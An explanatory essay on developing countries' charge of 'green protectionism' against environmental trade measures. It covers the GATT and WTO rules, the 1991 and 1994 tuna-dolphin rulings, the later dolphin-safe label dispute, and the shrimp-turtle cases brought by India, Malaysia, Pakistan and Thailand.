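# Green protectionism: developing countries' resistance to environmental trade measures, and what it suggests about AI restrictions

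## What is the charge of green protectionism, and which trade rules does it rest on?

Green protectionism is the use of environmental reasons to justify a trade barrier that shelters domestic producers. The phrase is usually an accusation rather than a proven finding. Developing countries' governments have made the charge since the early 1970s, and far more often since the early 1990s. They have made it against import bans, product standards and eco-labels, and more recently against the European Union's carbon charge on imports and its rules on deforestation. The governments that impose these measures reply that they are protecting dolphins, forests or the climate, and that they cannot hold their own producers to a standard while letting in goods made without meeting it.

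The dispute falls under the law of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which governments created in 1995 and which includes the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), in force since 1948. Members may charge tariffs up to ceilings they have agreed, but the GATT forbids most other ways of favouring home producers. A government that wants to shelter an industry therefore has a reason to look for a purpose that the rules permit, such as environmental protection. This makes it reasonable to suspect environmental trade measures in general, but it does not prove that any particular measure is protectionist.

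### Three complaints under one name

People who call a measure green protectionism may mean that it is protection in disguise, that it shifts costs onto poorer exporters, or that it imposes one country's priorities on others. They often mean all three, and the complaints overlap in practice. But each can be true while the other two are false, as an invented case shows.

Suppose that a rich country, Norland, bans leather from any tannery that releases untreated chromium into a river. Norland's tanners have been losing sales to Westmark, an equally rich neighbour with an equally strict river law. The ban accepts only certificates from Norland's laboratories, which have a two-year waiting list, and the tanners' association drafted that clause. The ban is disguised protection, but it harms no poor country, because none sells leather to Norland, and Westmark already wanted clean rivers.

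In a different version of the case, Norland closed its last tannery decades ago, so the ban protects no domestic producer. Its leather comes from Suran, a poor country whose parliament passed the same river standard years earlier and whose tanneries obey it. The ban adds a requirement to prove compliance, with a test on every shipment that costs more than a small tannery earns from it. Small tanneries lose their market, while Norland's shoppers can buy leather from elsewhere at no extra cost. Here the complaint about cost is justified, but the other two complaints are not.

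In a last version of the example, Norland still has no tanneries, and it pays for Suran's treatment plants and for the tests. But the river never leaves Suran, and Suran's parliament had debated a river law and decided to spend its inspectors' time on drinking water first. Suran pays nothing, but Norland has overruled a decision that was Suran's to make.

Each complaint needs different evidence. Showing that a measure is disguised protection requires examining its text, who asked for it, whether home producers face the same obligation, whether a milder rule would have worked, and who gained sales afterwards. The complaint about cost needs figures on compliance spending, on exports before and after, and on how much of the cost buyers or aid donors covered, but the motive is irrelevant. The complaint about imposition depends on where the harm falls and whether the affected government ever accepted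 the aim. Harm to a river inside Suran differs from harm to a shared ocean or the atmosphere, where Norland has a stake of its own. None of this evidence settles whether the ban works, because a rule that tanners wrote for their own benefit may still keep chromium out of the water.

### The rules on goods

*Trade and Environment at the WTO* (WTO Secretariat, 2004) sets out the provisions that matter most. Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, requires a member to treat the goods of every other member no less favourably than those of any other country. Article III, the national treatment rule, requires it to treat imported goods, once inside the market, no worse than equivalent domestic ones. Article XI prohibits quantitative restrictions, meaning bans and quotas, to push governments towards tariffs, which are more visible and less distorting. Norland's leather ban breaches Article XI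 on its face, whatever its motive, and several real environmental bans have been found to breach it too.

A defending government then turns to Article XX, the list of general exceptions. Paragraph (b) excuses measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". Paragraph (g) excuses measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources, if the government also restricts domestic production or consumption. The government must prove first that its measure fits one of the paragraphs, and then that it satisfies the article's opening words, known as the chapeau. The chapeau forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination "between countries where the same conditions prevail" and disguised restrictions on trade. A separate exception, Article XXI, covers security.

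Each step has acquired its own tests. In a 1990 ruling on Thailand's restrictions on imported cigarettes, a GATT panel read "necessary" strictly: the restrictions qualified only if Thailand could not reasonably be expected to use an alternative less inconsistent with the GATT. The WTO's appeal court, the Appellate Body, later moved to weighing how much a measure contributes to its aim, how important that aim is and how much the measure restricts trade. The more vital the interest, the more easily a measure counts as necessary. An environmental measure passed the test for the first time in a dispute over asbestos. Paragraph (g) sets a looser test than necessity, a "substantial relationship" between the measure and conservation, but its condition on domestic restrictions excludes measures that impose on foreigners what the government does not impose on its own firms.

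Under the chapeau, judges examine how a government applies its measure much more than what the measure contains. The dispute over shrimp and sea turtles produced two questions about unjustifiable discrimination, namely whether the government made a serious effort to negotiate and whether the measure is flexible. To detect a disguised restriction, panels have asked whether the government announced the measure publicly, whether its application also amounts to arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, and what its "design, architecture and revealing structure" shows. They infer the measure's purpose from how it is designed, so no official has to admit to it.

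Of the complaints in the Norland case, disguise fits these rules most clearly. The questions about negotiation and flexibility partly cover imposition. Cost is covered least, because neither the two paragraphs nor the chapeau mentions an exporter's ability to pay. A poor country's lawyers have to raise it through the phrase about the same conditions, or by arguing that the measure is too rigid. A government with a good complaint about who pays can therefore lose in Geneva.

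A distinction between a product and how it was made underlies all of these provisions. Article III compares imports with "like" domestic products, and two hides may be identical even if only one came from a tannery with a treatment plant. Trade lawyers call this a difference in process and production method. Some processes leave a trace in the product, such as pesticide residue on fruit, and a rule about that trace is an ordinary product rule. When the process leaves no trace, the importing country is using access to its market to regulate conduct abroad. A GATT panel relied on this distinction in 1991 when it sided with Mexico against a United States embargo on tuna caught in ways that killed dolphins, though later rulings loosened the distinction.

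### How a dispute runs

Only governments can bring a case, so a tannery shut out of Norland's market must first persuade its own trade ministry to act. The ministry requests consultations, and if these fail, a panel, normally of three people, hears both sides and writes a report. Other governments may join as third parties to give their views. The report becomes binding only when the membership adopts it.

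Before 1995, GATT members adopted panel reports by consensus, so the losing government could block a report. *20 Years of Debate on Environment, Trade and Sustainable Development* (Deere Birkbeck, 2016) lists six GATT cases between 1982 and 1994 in which panels tested environmental or health measures against Article XX. Members never adopted three of the six reports, and the United States was the defendant in all three. They did adopt the report against Thailand. Six cases are a small sample, and not every unadopted report was vetoed (the report on Mexico's complaint was set aside while Mexico and the United States negotiated), but the pattern gave weaker countries little reason to trust the procedure. Mexico was the only developing country among the complainants, and in this period developing countries made the charge of green protectionism mostly in meetings rather than in formal disputes.

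The founders of the WTO reversed the adoption rule, so that members now adopt a report unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. In return, the losing side gained a right to appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a court of seven members, three of whom hear each case. Successive United States administrations complained that the court had exceeded its mandate and refused to agree to new appointments, and in December 2019 the number of sitting members fell below three. Members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so a government that loses can now file an appeal that nobody is there to hear, which lawyers call appealing into the void. The winner then has a favourable report but no authority to retaliate. In 2020 the European Union, China, Brazil and a number of others agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators instead, but the United States,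 India and Indonesia were not in that group. In disputes involving a government outside the group, the loser can again block the report.

### The argument before 1991

Trade officials were among the first to express concern in writing that pollution policy could obstruct trade and become a new kind of protectionism. In 1971, the GATT secretariat contributed a study reflecting this concern, *Industrial Pollution Control and International Trade*, to preparations for the United Nations' Stockholm conference on the human environment.

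The developing countries' argument took shape in June of that year at Founex, near Geneva, where the conference's secretary-general had convened twenty-seven experts, including Gamani Corea of Sri Lanka and Mahbub ul Haq of Pakistan. The *Founex Report on Development and Environment* (1971), by Adamovic, Alexander, Amin and colleagues, argues that when rich countries tighten their standards, their producers' costs rise. The producers then call for taxes or bans on imports made under laxer rules, and organised lobbies join in. Farm goods suffer first, and perhaps chemicals next. Eventually the case for exclusion extends to anything from a "sweated environment". The experts thought this argument as fallacious as the old complaint about sweated labour, "but even harder to beat".

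The panel objected to only some environmental barriers, and its distinctions have held up well. If cleaner technology cut demand for lead or high-sulphur fuel, exporters could ask for early warning and help with adjustment, but had no grounds for complaint. Some European countries had already banned fruit and vegetables with traces of the pesticide DDT, and the panel accepted such health rules as long as governments agreed on maximum levels internationally. It feared unilateral, unrealistic standards invoked arbitrarily, and above all it feared that countries would move from judging a product to judging the surroundings in which it was made. At that point, the experts wrote, "the alarm bells should ring all over the world".

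The panel made these predictions without trade figures, and it conceded that some of the fears might be no more than those the weak always have in dealing with the strong. It also thought that natural products might regain some of the market from polluting synthetics, and that industries that had become expensive to run in rich countries might move, on terms set by the receiving governments. Seminars in Bangkok, Addis Ababa, Mexico City and Beirut strongly endorsed the report, according to the United Nations' *Development and Environment* (1971), a paper for the conference. In that paper, the Secretary-General admitted that nobody yet knew enough to say what the net effect on international economic relations would be.

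At Stockholm in June 1972, governments turned these worries into recommendations. The United Nations' *Development and Environment* (1972) contains the text of Recommendation 103, which covers all the complaints of the Norland case. Under it, states should not use environmental concerns as a pretext for discriminatory trade policies. Industrialised countries should not transfer the burden of their environmental policies to developing ones, and where stricter standards hurt exports, governments should work out compensation. Nobody should expect uniform standards, except where the damage concerns other countries. The recommendation was not binding, and its provision on compensation went furthest beyond Article XX. Governments returned to part of the text twenty years later, in Principle 12 of the Rio Declaration.

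Recommendation 103 also referred to the Group on Environmental Measures and International Trade, which the GATT's members had set up in November 1971. The group could meet only if a member asked, and no member asked for twenty years. IISD, a Canadian research institute on sustainable development, says that creating the group was presumably a defensive move to keep trade questions inside the GATT and away from a less predictable UN conference. This motive is inferred, but the twenty years without a request are consistent with it.

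Negotiators of the Tokyo Round (1973–1979) wrote a code on technical standards that called for non-discrimination and openness. In 1982 several developing countries raised the concern that rich countries were still exporting to them goods banned at home as hazardous. A GATT working group on the problem followed in 1989. According to Deere Birkbeck, it met fifteen times without substantive result. She adds that some policymakers in poorer countries thought lax standards attracted investors, which gave them a different reason to resist foreign rules from the one their diplomats put forward.

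### Which developing countries?

The WTO has no definition of a developing country. Members declare themselves developing, and others may contest their use of the privileges that follow, such as longer transition periods. The United Nations keeps a formal list only of the least developed countries. The label has covered Singapore and South Korea as well as Tanzania. South Korea and Brazil said in 2019 that they would not seek such privileges in future negotiations, and China said much the same in September 2025 while still calling itself a developing country. Developing countries do not face a lighter test under Article XX.

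Countries' interests differ more than the label suggests, depending on what they sell, whom they compete with, and whether their exporters can prove compliance more cheaply than rivals can. If Suran had clean tanneries and a good laboratory, it might welcome Norland's ban, because the ban would shut out the country next door.

The differences showed after the members of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a bloc of smaller rich countries chaired by Austria, asked the GATT in early 1991 to revive the dormant group with a wider task. The European Community, the United States and Canada backed them. *Cautious Moves Towards GATT Involvement on Environment* (Raghavan, 1991) records individual countries' positions in the May consultations, though it relies on participants' accounts and appeared in a bulletin sympathetic to developing countries. Malaysia, speaking for the Asian countries,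 wanted a purely factual secretariat paper first. India objected that the group's mandate was too narrow for the discussion EFTA sought, and that letting a working party rewrite its own terms would set a bad precedent. Argentina, a farm exporter, answered that subsidised agriculture in rich countries was itself doing harm through heavy use of fertilisers and pesticides, and that the trade round then under way was the way to fix this. Mexico and Colombia also put that round first. Chile doubted that the group was still valid, and Tanzania feared a clash with preparations for the Rio summit.

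Positions did not divide neatly between rich and poor countries either. Japan shared the Asian preference for a step-by-step approach, while Hungary and Yugoslavia leaned towards EFTA's position. Raghavan (1991) reported in *GATT Debate Shows "Some Convergence", But* that when the GATT Council debated the matter at the end of May, several speakers from industrial countries also questioned trade action against foreign production processes.

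Malaysia was cautious because the environment ministry of Austria, the country pressing hardest for the group, was threatening to use labelling rules to restrict imports of tropical timber from Malaysia and Indonesia. Austria imposed the restrictions in 1992, and Malaysia threatened trade sanctions in return. The GATT Council finally agreed on 8 October 1991 to convene the group, five weeks after the panel in the tuna case had circulated its report.

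## What did Mexico win and lose in the tuna and dolphin cases?

In the eastern tropical Pacific, large yellowfin tuna swim beneath schools of dolphins. Fishing crews there find the tuna by looking for dolphins, then chase the dolphins and encircle them and the tuna with a purse seine, a long net that a small boat draws around the school and the main vessel winches shut from below. Dolphins die in the net unless the crew takes care to free them. GATT's *United States – Restrictions on Imports of Tuna* (1991), the panel report on Mexico's complaint, notes that nobody had observed this association between tuna and dolphins in other oceans. GATT's 1994 report of the same title, on a later European complaint, gives estimates of 133,000 dolphin deaths in 1986 and 27,500 in 1991.

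The United States Congress had responded to these deaths with the Marine Mammal Protection Act of 1972. Regulators gave American tuna boats a single collective permit, which by 1990 allowed them to kill up to 20,500 dolphins a year in these waters. The act also banned fish from countries whose fleets killed more marine mammals than American standards allowed, and in 1988 Congress set the terms for yellowfin tuna. An exporting government had to prove that it regulated its boats much as the United States did. It also had to prove that from 1990 its fleet killed, on average, no more than 1.25 times as many dolphins each time it set a net as the American fleet did in the same period. Two vulnerable stocks were also capped as shares of the fleet's total kill, the eastern spinner dolphin at 15 per cent and the coastal spotted dolphin at 2 per cent.

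### A limit known only afterwards

Because the rule compared the two fleets over the same period, Mexico could not learn its limit until the season had ended. Suppose that Mexican boats set 5,000 nets in a year and kill 20,000 dolphins, an average of 4 per net. The American average the year before was also 4, so Mexican officials expect a limit of 5 and think their fleet is safe. But the actual limit depends on how many dolphins American crews kill per net that same year.

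| American average this season | Mexico's limit (1.25 times) | Mexico's average | Mexican tuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | enters |
| 3.4 | 4.25 | 4.0 | enters |
| 3.0 | 3.75 | 4.0 | banned |

The Mexican fleet behaves identically in every row of the table. Mexico's limit depended on the American average, and one net could move that average further as American boats left the area. Mexico told the panel that only four still fished there. If those four set 100 nets and kill 300 dolphins, the American average is 3 per net and Mexican tuna is banned. If one of those nets kills 100 more, the average rises to 4, the limit rises to 5, and the same Mexican tuna may enter. Mexico argued that its limit would fall to zero if American boats stopped setting nets on dolphins altogether. The United States replied that it had not yet decided how the law would apply in that event.

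The actual calculation was even harder to predict, because American officials weighted their own fleet's figure by the species each foreign fleet had caught and where. For 1987, the adjusted American average was 45.38 dolphins per net in the comparison with Ecuador and 2.31 in the comparison with Panama. The United States defended the weighting as the only fair method and said it had raised the limit for foreign fleets in 16 of 20 comparisons between 1986 and 1989. It also pointed out that foreign boats were allowed a 25 per cent margin and had no absolute ceiling, while American boats had one.

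The embargo on Mexico, however, began with a fixed limit rather than the moving average. In September 1990 the Commerce Department found Mexico's record comparable to the American fleet's and lifted a short-lived ban. A court then ordered a new ban from 10 October, because Mexico had not proved that eastern spinners made up less than 15 per cent of its dolphin kill over a full season. Mexico objected to this limit because the American fleet's permit allowed 2,750 eastern spinner deaths, equal to almost 22 per cent of all the dolphins the fleet killed in 1989.

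### Mexico's evidence of protectionism

Mexico argued that the embargo was a disguised restriction on trade. It said a measure could be disguised even if its effect on trade was openly announced, because a government could present a trade measure as serving some other purpose. Mexico relied mostly on history as evidence. The United States had earlier embargoed tuna from Mexico and other countries because they kept American boats out of their waters. A congressman had said publicly that the dolphin embargo should stay until Mexico opened its waters. According to Mexico, Congress had tightened the rules for the eastern tropical Pacific only after most of the American fleet had moved elsewhere. The fleet had repeatedly asked its government for protection, and American negotiators had left tuna out of their offer to abolish tariffs on fish. Mexico also argued that the limit on dolphin deaths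 was designed to protect American boats, since it loosened whenever those boats killed more dolphins.

The United States answered that it had imposed the older embargoes under a different law and for different reasons. It said the congressman had spoken after the ban began, about an unrelated bill, and that the 1988 rules came before most of the fleet left. It also argued that the ban gave American producers little protection, because only 20 per cent of American tuna imports were yellowfin from these waters. More than 38 per cent of that yellowfin came from Panama and Ecuador in 1990, and both countries could sell freely because they had forbidden their crews to set nets on dolphins. Mexico thought that 20 per cent of the market was still large enough to be worth protecting.

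The remark by one congressman proves little. The panel could have checked the dates to settle whether the fleet left before or after the rules changed, but it did not. The commercial effect is easier to establish than the motive, because once American boats fished elsewhere, the embargo did them little harm and removed competitors. There is also evidence against a protectionist motive. Conservation groups had brought the complaint that led to the embargo, and the administration of George H. W. Bush later promised to seek its repeal, which it would have had no reason to do if it were using dolphins to shelter its tuna fleet. *Dolphins and Tuna* (Charnovitz 1994) reports that Congress refused.

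Indonesia made the accusation of protectionism most bluntly. It told the panel that this was the twenty-third time the United States had embargoed tuna, starting with Spain in 1975, and that Washington was using the act to shield its producers "by exploiting public sympathy for dolphins". It also warned that boats would move to other waters and that American sanctions would follow them. The United States did have a long history of tuna embargoes, and Charnovitz lists Congo, El Salvador, Peru and Senegal among the earlier targets, but the purposes varied. It banned Spanish tuna in 1975 because overfishing was undermining the region's tuna conservation programme.

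### What other governments wanted

*Mexico-U.S. Dispute on Tuna Imports for GATT Panel* (Raghavan, 1991) reported that more than 25 countries, an unusually large number, declared an interest when the GATT Council referred the case to a panel in February 1991. None of those that later made submissions defended the embargo, but the developing countries among them had different things at stake.

Venezuela was under the same embargo and had the most detailed case. The Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, the treaty body for these fisheries, had advised crews to catch adult tuna, which swim with dolphins, rather than young tuna, which have not yet bred. Venezuela said that its boats had followed this advice while taking all possible measures to spare the dolphins, and that the United States had punished them for it. It also asked whether, by the same reasoning, a country could refuse farm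 products from a state that ran no food programme for its poor.

Thailand canned tuna that other countries had caught, and supplied 71 per cent of American canned tuna imports by quantity in 1989. It was concerned about the law's "intermediary nations" embargo, which extended the ban to countries that bought tuna from an embargoed fleet, because canners could not know in advance which fleets would fail the test. The Philippines, another large exporter, had the same concern. Senegal complained that the embargo had hurt its own sales, because Mexican boats shut out of the American market had moved into Senegal's traditional markets and pushed down the price. It asked only for a quick settlement. Panama and Ecuador had already chosen to comply, and so gained from Mexico's exclusion.

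### What the panel decided

The panel first rejected the American argument that the embargo only enforced at the border a rule that American boats also had to follow. It reasoned that the national treatment rule compares products, and that the way a crew treats dolphins "could not possibly affect tuna as a product". The embargo therefore fell under Article XI, and the United States needed an exception under Article XX.

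Paragraph (b), on animal life and health, does not specify whether the animals must be inside the importing country. From the drafting history, the panel concluded that the negotiators of the 1940s had been thinking of sanitary rules that protected life within the importing country. It also reasoned that, under the American reading, each government could decide by itself which policies others must follow to keep their trading rights, and the GATT would offer legal security only to countries with identical regulations. It applied the same reasoning to paragraph (g), on natural resources, adding that a country can effectively control the production or consumption of a resource only within its own jurisdiction. Seven years later, in the dispute over shrimp and turtles, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted a measure's aim of conserving animals that also live in foreign waters.

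The panel also found that the embargo would not be justified even if the exceptions covered dolphins abroad. The United States had not shown that it had exhausted the alternatives, particularly negotiation. And because the limit kept changing, the Mexican authorities could not know at any given time whether they complied, so the panel could not regard the limit as "necessary" to protect dolphins or as "primarily aimed" at conserving them.

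The finding about negotiation is the most open to challenge. Charnovitz points out that the United States had sought international agreements on dolphins since the early 1970s. In January 1991, the month Mexico asked for a panel, governments meeting in California agreed to put observers on all large boats and reduce dolphin deaths that year. Mexico refused to join, and it had left the tuna commission in 1978, shortly after the commission began to study dolphins. Charnovitz also notes that the commission's work on dolphins succeeded only after the United States had imposed embargoes. This sequence fits the view that pressure led the fishing nations to negotiate, but most of the fall in deaths between 1986 and 1991 came before the embargo on Mexico took lasting effect. The threat of an embargo had existed since 1988, and crews were also using better gear.

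The panel never ruled on disguised protection, because the embargo failed under the paragraphs of Article XX and the panel did not reach the chapeau. It said that setting a ceiling in advance for American boats and afterwards for foreign ones "could give rise to legitimate concern", but made no finding on that either. Mexico thus won on its complaint that the United States was imposing its policy on others. The panel did not test Mexico's evidence about the fleet and the older embargoes, or the American reply.

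The panel stressed that the GATT left governments free to regulate their own producers, and it did not treat the American policy as illegitimate. It suggested that members who wanted trade measures of this kind should amend the agreement or grant a waiver, with limits to prevent abuse.

### A victory without effect

Members never adopted the report, and the usual explanation is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which Mexico, the United States and Canada began to negotiate in June 1991. NAFTA would need votes in Congress, where a public fight over dolphins could only lose Mexico support. The evidence for this explanation is the timing and Mexico's interests more than any official admission, but access to the whole American market was clearly worth more to Mexico than access for tuna.

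The embargo stayed in place. In 1992 nine governments, including Mexico and the United States, agreed through the tuna commission to cut permitted dolphin deaths from 19,500 in 1993 to fewer than 5,000 in 1999. Congress nevertheless offered different terms that autumn: the United States would admit tuna from any country that promised to stop setting nets on dolphins for five years. Mexico and Venezuela objected, and by mid-1994 no embargoed country had accepted.

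The countries under the intermediary embargo also had no remedy, because the report had not been adopted. The European Community brought its own case in 1992, joined by the Netherlands on behalf of the Netherlands Antilles. Costa Rica, by then on the list of intermediary nations, told the new panel that using trade restrictions to impose domestic environmental goals could lead to new protectionist policies. It also said that barriers to poor countries' exports slowed the growth they needed to pay for environmental protection. Venezuela asked what would stop a country from next refusing goods from places with low wages. It added that rich countries' standards were not always higher, since its own limit on driftnets was stricter than the American one.

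The panel, chaired by a Brazilian, ruled against the United States in May 1994 but abandoned part of the 1991 reasoning. It found nothing in Article XX that confined conservation to a country's own territory, and accepted that protecting dolphins in the Pacific was a legitimate aim. The panel rejected the embargoes because they could protect dolphins only if other governments changed their policies, and it held that GATT members had never agreed to let one another use embargoes for that purpose. Its objection was only to this coercion, and it did not address whether the embargoes also sheltered American producers. Members did not adopt the report.

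### The label

The United States readmitted Mexican tuna in 2000, after Congress changed the law. By then the larger obstacle was the "dolphin safe" label. Under the Dolphin Protection Consumer Information Act of 1990, a seller could use the label for purse-seine tuna from the eastern tropical Pacific only with evidence that the crew had not set its nets on dolphins. The label was voluntary, but big American canners were already saying in 1991 that they no longer bought tuna caught with dolphins.

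Mexico challenged the US "dolphin-safe" label in its first case and lost. The 1991 panel held that tuna could be sold freely without the label, that any advantage came from consumers' choices, and that the rule applied to every fleet fishing in the eastern tropical Pacific. Australia defended the label while opposing the US embargo. Venezuela called the label blatantly discriminatory because American boats that had left the area could use it almost automatically.

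Mexico tried again at the WTO in 2008 (DS381), relying mainly on the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers product standards and labels. In 2012 the Appellate Body ruled in its favour. Law Insider's *Summary of Key Panel/AB Findings* records that the dolphin-safe label counted as a mandatory technical regulation because the law laid down a single set of conditions for any claim about dolphin safety. The Appellate Body also found that the rules worsened the competitive position of Mexican tuna, and that the United States had not shown that the harm came solely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The rules were not "even-handed", because American officials demanded strict proof for tuna from the eastern tropical Pacific and much less for tuna from elsewhere, although other fishing methods also kill dolphins.

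That ruling gave Mexico less than it seemed to. According to *In Major Win, U.S. Rights Vindicated After Years of Litigation with Mexico*, an account by the United States Trade Representative's office, the WTO's judges never accepted Mexico's argument that setting nets on dolphins could itself be "dolphin safe". If the fault was unequal treatment, the United States could fix it by setting stricter rules for other fleets, without giving the label to Mexican boats.

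The United States changed its rules in July 2013, but in November 2015 the Appellate Body found that the new rules still discriminated. Mexico then asked to impose $472.3 million a year in retaliation. In April 2017 an arbitrator allowed $163.23 million, which was his estimate of Mexico's annual loss, according to Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia. Mexico had planned to apply the sanctions to American corn syrup, according to The Daily Herald's *WTO lets Mexico slap trade sanctions on US in tuna row*. The WTO's members authorised the retaliation in May.

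By then the United States had changed its rules again. In March 2016 it tightened the checks on tuna from other oceans where dolphins were at greater risk, and in April it asked for a panel to confirm that it now complied. The panel agreed in October 2017, and the Appellate Body upheld the decision on 14 December 2018. Under that ruling, the test was whether the rules were even-handed "in light of the particular circumstances of the case". Robert Lighthizer, the US Trade Representative, said in USTR's *United States Secures Final Win in Tuna / Dolphin-Safe Labeling Dispute with Mexico* (2018) that the WTO should not encourage attacks on "fair and neutral environmental measures".

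IR Global's *No Mexican Sanctions on U.S. Exports as WTO Ends Dolphin-Safe Tuna Case* notes that Mexico never imposed the sanctions. In the United States, its boats could still sell tuna caught with dolphins, but without the dolphin-safe label, as when the case began.

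## What did the shrimp and turtle ruling change for Asian exporters?

A sea turtle caught in a shrimp trawl net cannot surface to breathe. A turtle excluder device is an angled metal grid across the narrow end of the net that lets shrimp through and steers turtles towards an escape opening. The United States issued regulations in 1987 that required its own trawlers to fit the devices or shorten their tows. In November 1989 Congress extended the requirement to foreign fleets in Section 609 of Public Law 101-162.

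Section 609 bans imports of wild-caught shrimp from any country unless the State Department has certified it that year. A country can qualify if its fishing poses no threat to turtles, for instance because its waters are too cold for them or its crews haul small nets by hand. Otherwise, its turtle protection programme and its rate of turtle captures must be comparable to those of the United States. Farmed shrimp may enter from anywhere if they have spent at least 30 days in ponds. Congress also directed the Secretary of State to open negotiations "as soon as possible" with every government whose fleets might harm turtles.

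At first the law did not affect Asian exporters. According to the Appellate Body's 1998 report, the State Department applied the ban only to fourteen countries around the Caribbean and the western Atlantic. Earth Island Institute, a conservation group, sued, and in December 1995 the US Court of International Trade ordered the department to apply the ban worldwide by 1 May 1996. The department asked for more time, and the court refused. Officials who wanted to protect American shrimpers would probably have welcomed a wider ban, so the department's resistance is evidence against a protectionist motive in the administration, though not in Congress.

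On 8 October 1996, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand jointly requested consultations at the WTO (case DS58). The same day, the American court ruled that shrimp from an uncertified country could not enter the United States, even if it was caught with turtle excluder devices. Indian boats that had fitted the devices were therefore shut out of the American market too.

### Four complainants with different stakes

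The four governments accepted that turtles needed protection, and none questioned whether the American policy was sincere. Their main objection concerned sovereignty. India, Pakistan and Thailand argued jointly on appeal that a country could not make access to its market depend on other governments adopting its policies. They said that if every WTO member did this for its own environmental aims, exporters would face many conflicting demands. They also argued that Washington should have sought an agreement first, as its own law directed.

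Malaysia argued separately and relied more on local facts. Two of the five turtle species covered by the American law, Kemp's ridley and the loggerhead, were absent or nearly absent from its waters, and its turtles did not live where its shrimp boats worked. It complained that some countries exempt from the device requirement were themselves killing turtles commercially and exploiting their eggs. It also said its only help with the technology had been a place at one regional workshop.

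India's most pressing concern was cost, since it estimated that it had about 47,000 mechanised nets. It had protected sea turtles by law since 1972, but enforcement was poor. *WTO dumps turtle protection*, an article in the American animal-welfare newspaper *Animal People*, reports that Orissa (now Odisha) had required excluder devices under a 1982 act. In March 1998 S. K. Patnaik of the Wildlife Institute of India complained to the state government of a "complete lack of enforcement", which he blamed for more than 10,000 turtle deaths.

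Pakistan had applied for certification and failed. The United States had certified Thailand on 1 May 1998, so Thailand had less at stake in lost sales by the time of the appeal. Animal People's *Wildlife lawsuits* (1998) notes that the certification came five weeks after a Thai conservationist warned that fishing and poaching had left Phuket's turtles in desperate trouble. American officials were checking whether a country required turtle excluder devices, so a country could pass while its turtles declined.

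The complainants also objected that the United States discriminated between shrimp based on how they were produced. A Thai shrimp farmed in a pond could enter when an identical one caught by a trawler from an uncertified country could not. But the exemption for farmed shrimp also reduced the harm to countries with ponds, and the Appellate Body later counted it in the measure's favour.

### The Appellate Body's reasoning

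The panel ruled for the complainants in the spring of 1998. It had consulted scientists on its own initiative because, according to the WTO's panel report, the two sides often cited the same documents to support opposite views. The panel held that Article XX could not excuse a ban that made market access depend on foreign governments' conservation policies, because such measures would undermine the trading system if other members copied them. David Schorr of the World Wildlife Fund told SUNS (1998), a trade bulletin, that the ruling had no "legal, scientific or economic justification".

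The United States appealed, and in October 1998 the Appellate Body rejected this reasoning. It observed that requiring exporting countries to adopt a policy chosen by the importer may be common among the measures that Article XX lists, and that disqualifying measures for this alone would make most of the exceptions useless. The complainants thus lost their argument that such requirements were unacceptable in principle, which the second tuna panel had accepted four years earlier.

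The judges then followed the order of Article XX, starting with paragraph (g), which covers exhaustible natural resources. India, Pakistan and Thailand argued that the phrase meant finite resources such as minerals, and Malaysia argued that living creatures belonged only under paragraph (b). The judges replied that a species able to reproduce can still die out. They read the 1940s wording in light of later treaties and the WTO agreement's preamble, which names sustainable development as an aim. The convention on trade in endangered species, which every party to the appeal had joined, listed all seven turtle species as threatened with extinction.

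Mexico had won its first tuna case partly because the dolphins were outside American territory. The Appellate Body declined to say whether paragraph (g) has any territorial limit. It found that the United States had a "sufficient nexus" with the turtles because they migrate and all five species covered by the law occur in American waters. It did not require proof that turtles nesting in Odisha ever reach Florida. It also found the ban closely connected to its aim, since the ban exempted shrimp whose capture could not harm turtles, and American boats had to follow the same rule. Paragraph (g) therefore covered Section 609.

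The ban failed under the chapeau because of how officials had applied it. The law required only a comparable programme, but officials checked whether a country required excluder devices and ignored its other efforts to protect turtles. American lawyers told the judges they knew of only one effective way to protect turtles from shrimp trawling. The Appellate Body held that a government may impose a uniform rule at home, but may not use an embargo to force the same programme on other countries without considering whether their conditions differ. Officials also refused shrimp caught with the approved device, which was hard to reconcile with the aim of saving turtles.

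American officials had also treated the first fourteen countries far better than later ones, as the judges' findings and the State Department's present list show:

| | Fourteen Caribbean and western Atlantic countries | The four complainants |
|---|---|---|
| Time to require the devices | Three years | Four months |
| Treaty on turtles | Concluded with countries of the Americas in 1996 | No proposal until those talks had ended |
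| Help with the technology | Substantial | Little |
| Certified in 2026 for a comparable turtle programme | Eight | None |

The United States argued that later countries needed less time because the devices had improved. The judges answered that better devices did not reduce the cost of drafting and enforcing rules for hundreds or thousands of boats. The United States was also not excused by the fact that one of its courts had set the deadline, because a state is responsible for the acts of its courts.

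Governments also had no chance to answer the arguments against them, received no written reasons and had no right of appeal. A country learned that it had been refused when its name was missing from the published list. Pakistan, Australia and Tunisia were among those refused.

The Appellate Body found the discrimination both unjustifiable and arbitrary, so it did not decide whether the ban was also a disguised restriction on trade. As in the tuna cases, the WTO's judges never ruled on the charge of green protectionism in its strict sense. The Appellate Body also held, over the complainants' objections, that panels may accept briefs they have not asked for.

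### Malaysia's second case

The United States left Section 609 unchanged but rewrote its guidelines in July 1999. A country could now be certified without using turtle excluder devices if it showed that its own programme was comparably effective. US officials had to take full account of differences in fishing conditions. Shrimp caught with the devices could again enter the United States from uncertified countries. American diplomats also joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia.

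Malaysia went back to the WTO alone in October 2000. The GATT compliance report of 2001 sets out its arguments. Malaysia said that the first ruling required the United States to conclude an agreement, since otherwise any government could offer to negotiate over its own standard and then impose it when the talks failed. It argued that the talks under way proved a less restrictive measure was available, so the ban should end. It also objected that the new guidelines dealt only with shrimp trawling, whereas Malaysian boats caught turtles while trawling for fish. Finally, it pointed out that the new exception for shrimp caught with turtle excluder devices might not last, because an American court had found that the law did not allow it.

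Other governments were divided. India and Thailand supported Malaysia on the American court's decision, and Australia agreed with Malaysia that an offer to negotiate was not enough. Japan and the European Communities thought a serious effort to negotiate was enough, though Japan wanted a more objective test of what counted as serious. The Europeans added that the complaint was premature because Malaysia had never applied for certification.

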